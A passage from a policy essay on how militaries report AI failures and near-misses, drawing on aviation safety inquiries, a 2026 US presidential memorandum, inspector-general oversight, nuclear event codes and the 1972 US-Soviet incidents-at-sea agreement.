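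Military flying is the best evidence that armed forces do learn from accidents. The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1947, and in recent decades it has usually had fewer than two. The definition of a major accident has changed and aircraft have improved, but investigations helped to improve the aircraft. After a serious crash the American services normally hold two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them, and a separate legal inquiry deals with responsibility and can publish its findings.

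The navy's release of the Truman investigations is another example. It took a year, but the findings criticized senior officers as well as the crew. However, the loss of an aircraft in the $80 million range is hard to hide when a whole strike group can see it. Most near-misses, like the boarding that never happened, leave no wreck and are easier to conceal.

### Who has to report an AI failure

In June 2026, a US presidential memorandum ordered an update to the autonomous weapons directive and set a broader policy on military AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the policy's aims as faster adoption of AI, with controllable systems and clear lines of accountability. The memorandum replaced a Biden administration one that came with a framework of concrete safeguards, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential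 Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change.

FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* explains that the memorandum gave two government bodies 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. These could require reports of near-misses, or only a yearly statement that an agency has followed the rules. The difference matters because a rule limited to harm would not cover the boarding of the Chinese ship, which caused no injury or damage.

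Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that responsibility for AI stays within the military chain of command instead of going to an outside regulator. There is a case for this, because commanders understand the circumstances and can order changes quickly. But it leaves the decision to report with the people the report may embarrass. For that reason, American aviation put one agency in charge of collecting reports and another in charge of punishment.

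Inspectors general could fill part of the gap, but Hegseth has been restricting their work. In September 2025 he announced an overhaul of the complaints process and promised "no more anonymous complaints", arguing that slow and frivolous cases had stalled careers. House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected that whistleblowers start many of the inspectors' audits and investigations. His concern about careers is legitimate, and NASA's method would address it, because the agency's analysts know who sent a report but don't pass the name on. Staff who studied harm to civilians have also left posts across the Pentagon, according to a letter to Hegseth from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, which cites an inspector general's evaluation of May 2026.

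Public databases can't replace internal reports. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from press articles. One entry, *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026), lists a fleet of uncrewed boats as a hazard although no harm had been reported. But a secret near-miss can't appear in the monitor unless it leaks to the press.

Nuclear forces offer a better model for internal reports. The American services grade nuclear events with code words, from "Broken Arrow" for a serious accident down to "Dull Sword" for a minor safety deficiency. A similar scale for AI would give analysts a routine way to report a false finding that somebody caught in time. The reports could stay classified and still reach every unit that uses the same software if someone outside those units collects them.

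Sharing information about near-misses with a rival is harder, but the American and Soviet navies did it. Under a 1972 agreement, they met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. The naval agreement worked partly because both sides had seen the same near-collisions. In the spring of 2026, China had no such view of the planned boarding, so American officials would have had to choose to tell China what had happened.
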